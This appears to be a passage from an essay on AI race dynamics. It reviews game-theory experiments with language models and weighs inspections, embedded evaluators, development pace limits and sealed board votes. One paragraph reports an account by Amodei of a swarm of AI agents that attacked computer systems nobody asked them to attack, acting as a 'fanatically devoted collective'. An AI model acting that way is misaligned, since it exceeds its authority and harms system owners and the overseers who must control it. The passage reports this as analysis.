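The first two versions come closer to testing the discontinuity effect, and their results are mixed. When playing for a team against rivals, Phi4 cooperated less, Cogito cooperated more and Qwen3 showed no real change. Cogito also showed the weakest understanding of the game. Each agent still chose alone, so the experiment did not test what happens when agents deliberate and make one joint decision. A better test would compare such groups with single agents, using the same model, payoffs and goals.

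Larger commercial models can be cooperative without being responsive. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in a game of shared risk. Six players start with 40 units each and can pay into a common pool over ten rounds. If the pool falls short of 120, a catastrophe may destroy everything they have kept. If they split the 120 equally, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each can expect to keep 28 on average when the risk of catastrophe is 30%, but only 4 when it is 90%.

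Four of the five models paid roughly an equal share at every level of risk above zero, and four paid even when there was no risk. Several correctly identified the strategy that would earn more, but their payments hardly changed. A model like this might be more useful to a committee as an adviser than as a negotiator, because it can identify the better option yet fail to act on it. A rival who knew the model's habits could also exploit them. The game had no opposing groups, so the models might behave differently in a contest.

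Several copies of one model would add little independent judgement to a committee. In the earlier voting example, five independent members deciding by majority were less likely to fight than one person, but five copies that always agree are as likely to favour a race as one copy. Two rivals that consult the same model might also tend to choose alike, which in theory gives both a reason to cooperate. But when Qwen3 and Phi4 played against copies of themselves without teams, they cooperated in barely a fifth of rounds.

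AI agents could also be more extremely loyal to their own group than people are. Amodei describes a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In his account, they acted as a "fanatically devoted collective" and sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, though he acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at his own company. His account mentions no rival group, so this was not an instance of the discontinuity effect. But it suggests that a group of agents may lack the human guilt and fear of blame that restrain some members of a committee.

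### Matching the rules to the motives

Inspections can help when committees race out of fear, even if inspectors miss many racers. Suppose a committee in a stag hunt thinks there is a 55% chance that its rival is taking care, but would need to think the chance was at least two-thirds to take care itself. Inspectors who catch half of all racers and wrongly accuse 5% of careful developers then find nothing wrong. The committee should raise its estimate to about 70%, which is high enough for it to take care. A more trusting ruler who started at 70% would have taken care without inspections, so inspections may matter more where committees decide.

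Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators fits this purpose. Outside staff would work inside each company with employee-like access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They can reassure another American company, but they do not tell the US government what a Chinese laboratory is doing, and Amodei concedes that verifying an agreement with an authoritarian government would be difficult.

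When greed drives the rivalry, rules have to limit what a side can gain by racing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a side gains 20 points by racing against a careful rival. If inspectors catch 80% of racers, the penalty has to exceed 25 points to cancel that gain. If the side also values each point of its lead over the rival at an extra half point, the penalty has to exceed about 42 points. Rules designed for decision-makers who care only about their own results may therefore be too weak for committees that want to win.

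A limit on the pace of AI development that binds every company could remove the reward for racing ahead instead of punishing those who try. Amodei proposes legal limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, along with required risk assessments and audits. A common objection is that national limits would let foreign rivals overtake. Lifland and colleagues reply that slower American progress would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That would reduce the advantage of defecting, but a country with a strong research programme of its own could still pull ahead.

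Countering the pressure of group loyalty means changing who learns how members vote. The accountability experiments suggested that groups would defect least if outsiders, but not fellow members, learned how each member voted. A company could have its directors send sealed votes on safety decisions to an outside auditor, so that colleagues see only the result. But directors would still argue in front of each other and might reveal their positions before voting.

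Anthropic's trust gives power to people who do not profit from the company's success. This weakens one motive for racing, but the trustees choose their own successors, so they answer mainly to one another. Christiano thinks the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which would make developers answerable to more people.

The rivalry determines how wide that audience has to be. An American regulator is an outsider to both Anthropic and OpenAI, and can press each to consider the other's interests and the public's. But in a race with China, the same regulator is on one side and may want its own country's companies to win. Restraint between states would require inspectors or some other audience that both governments have reason to satisfy.
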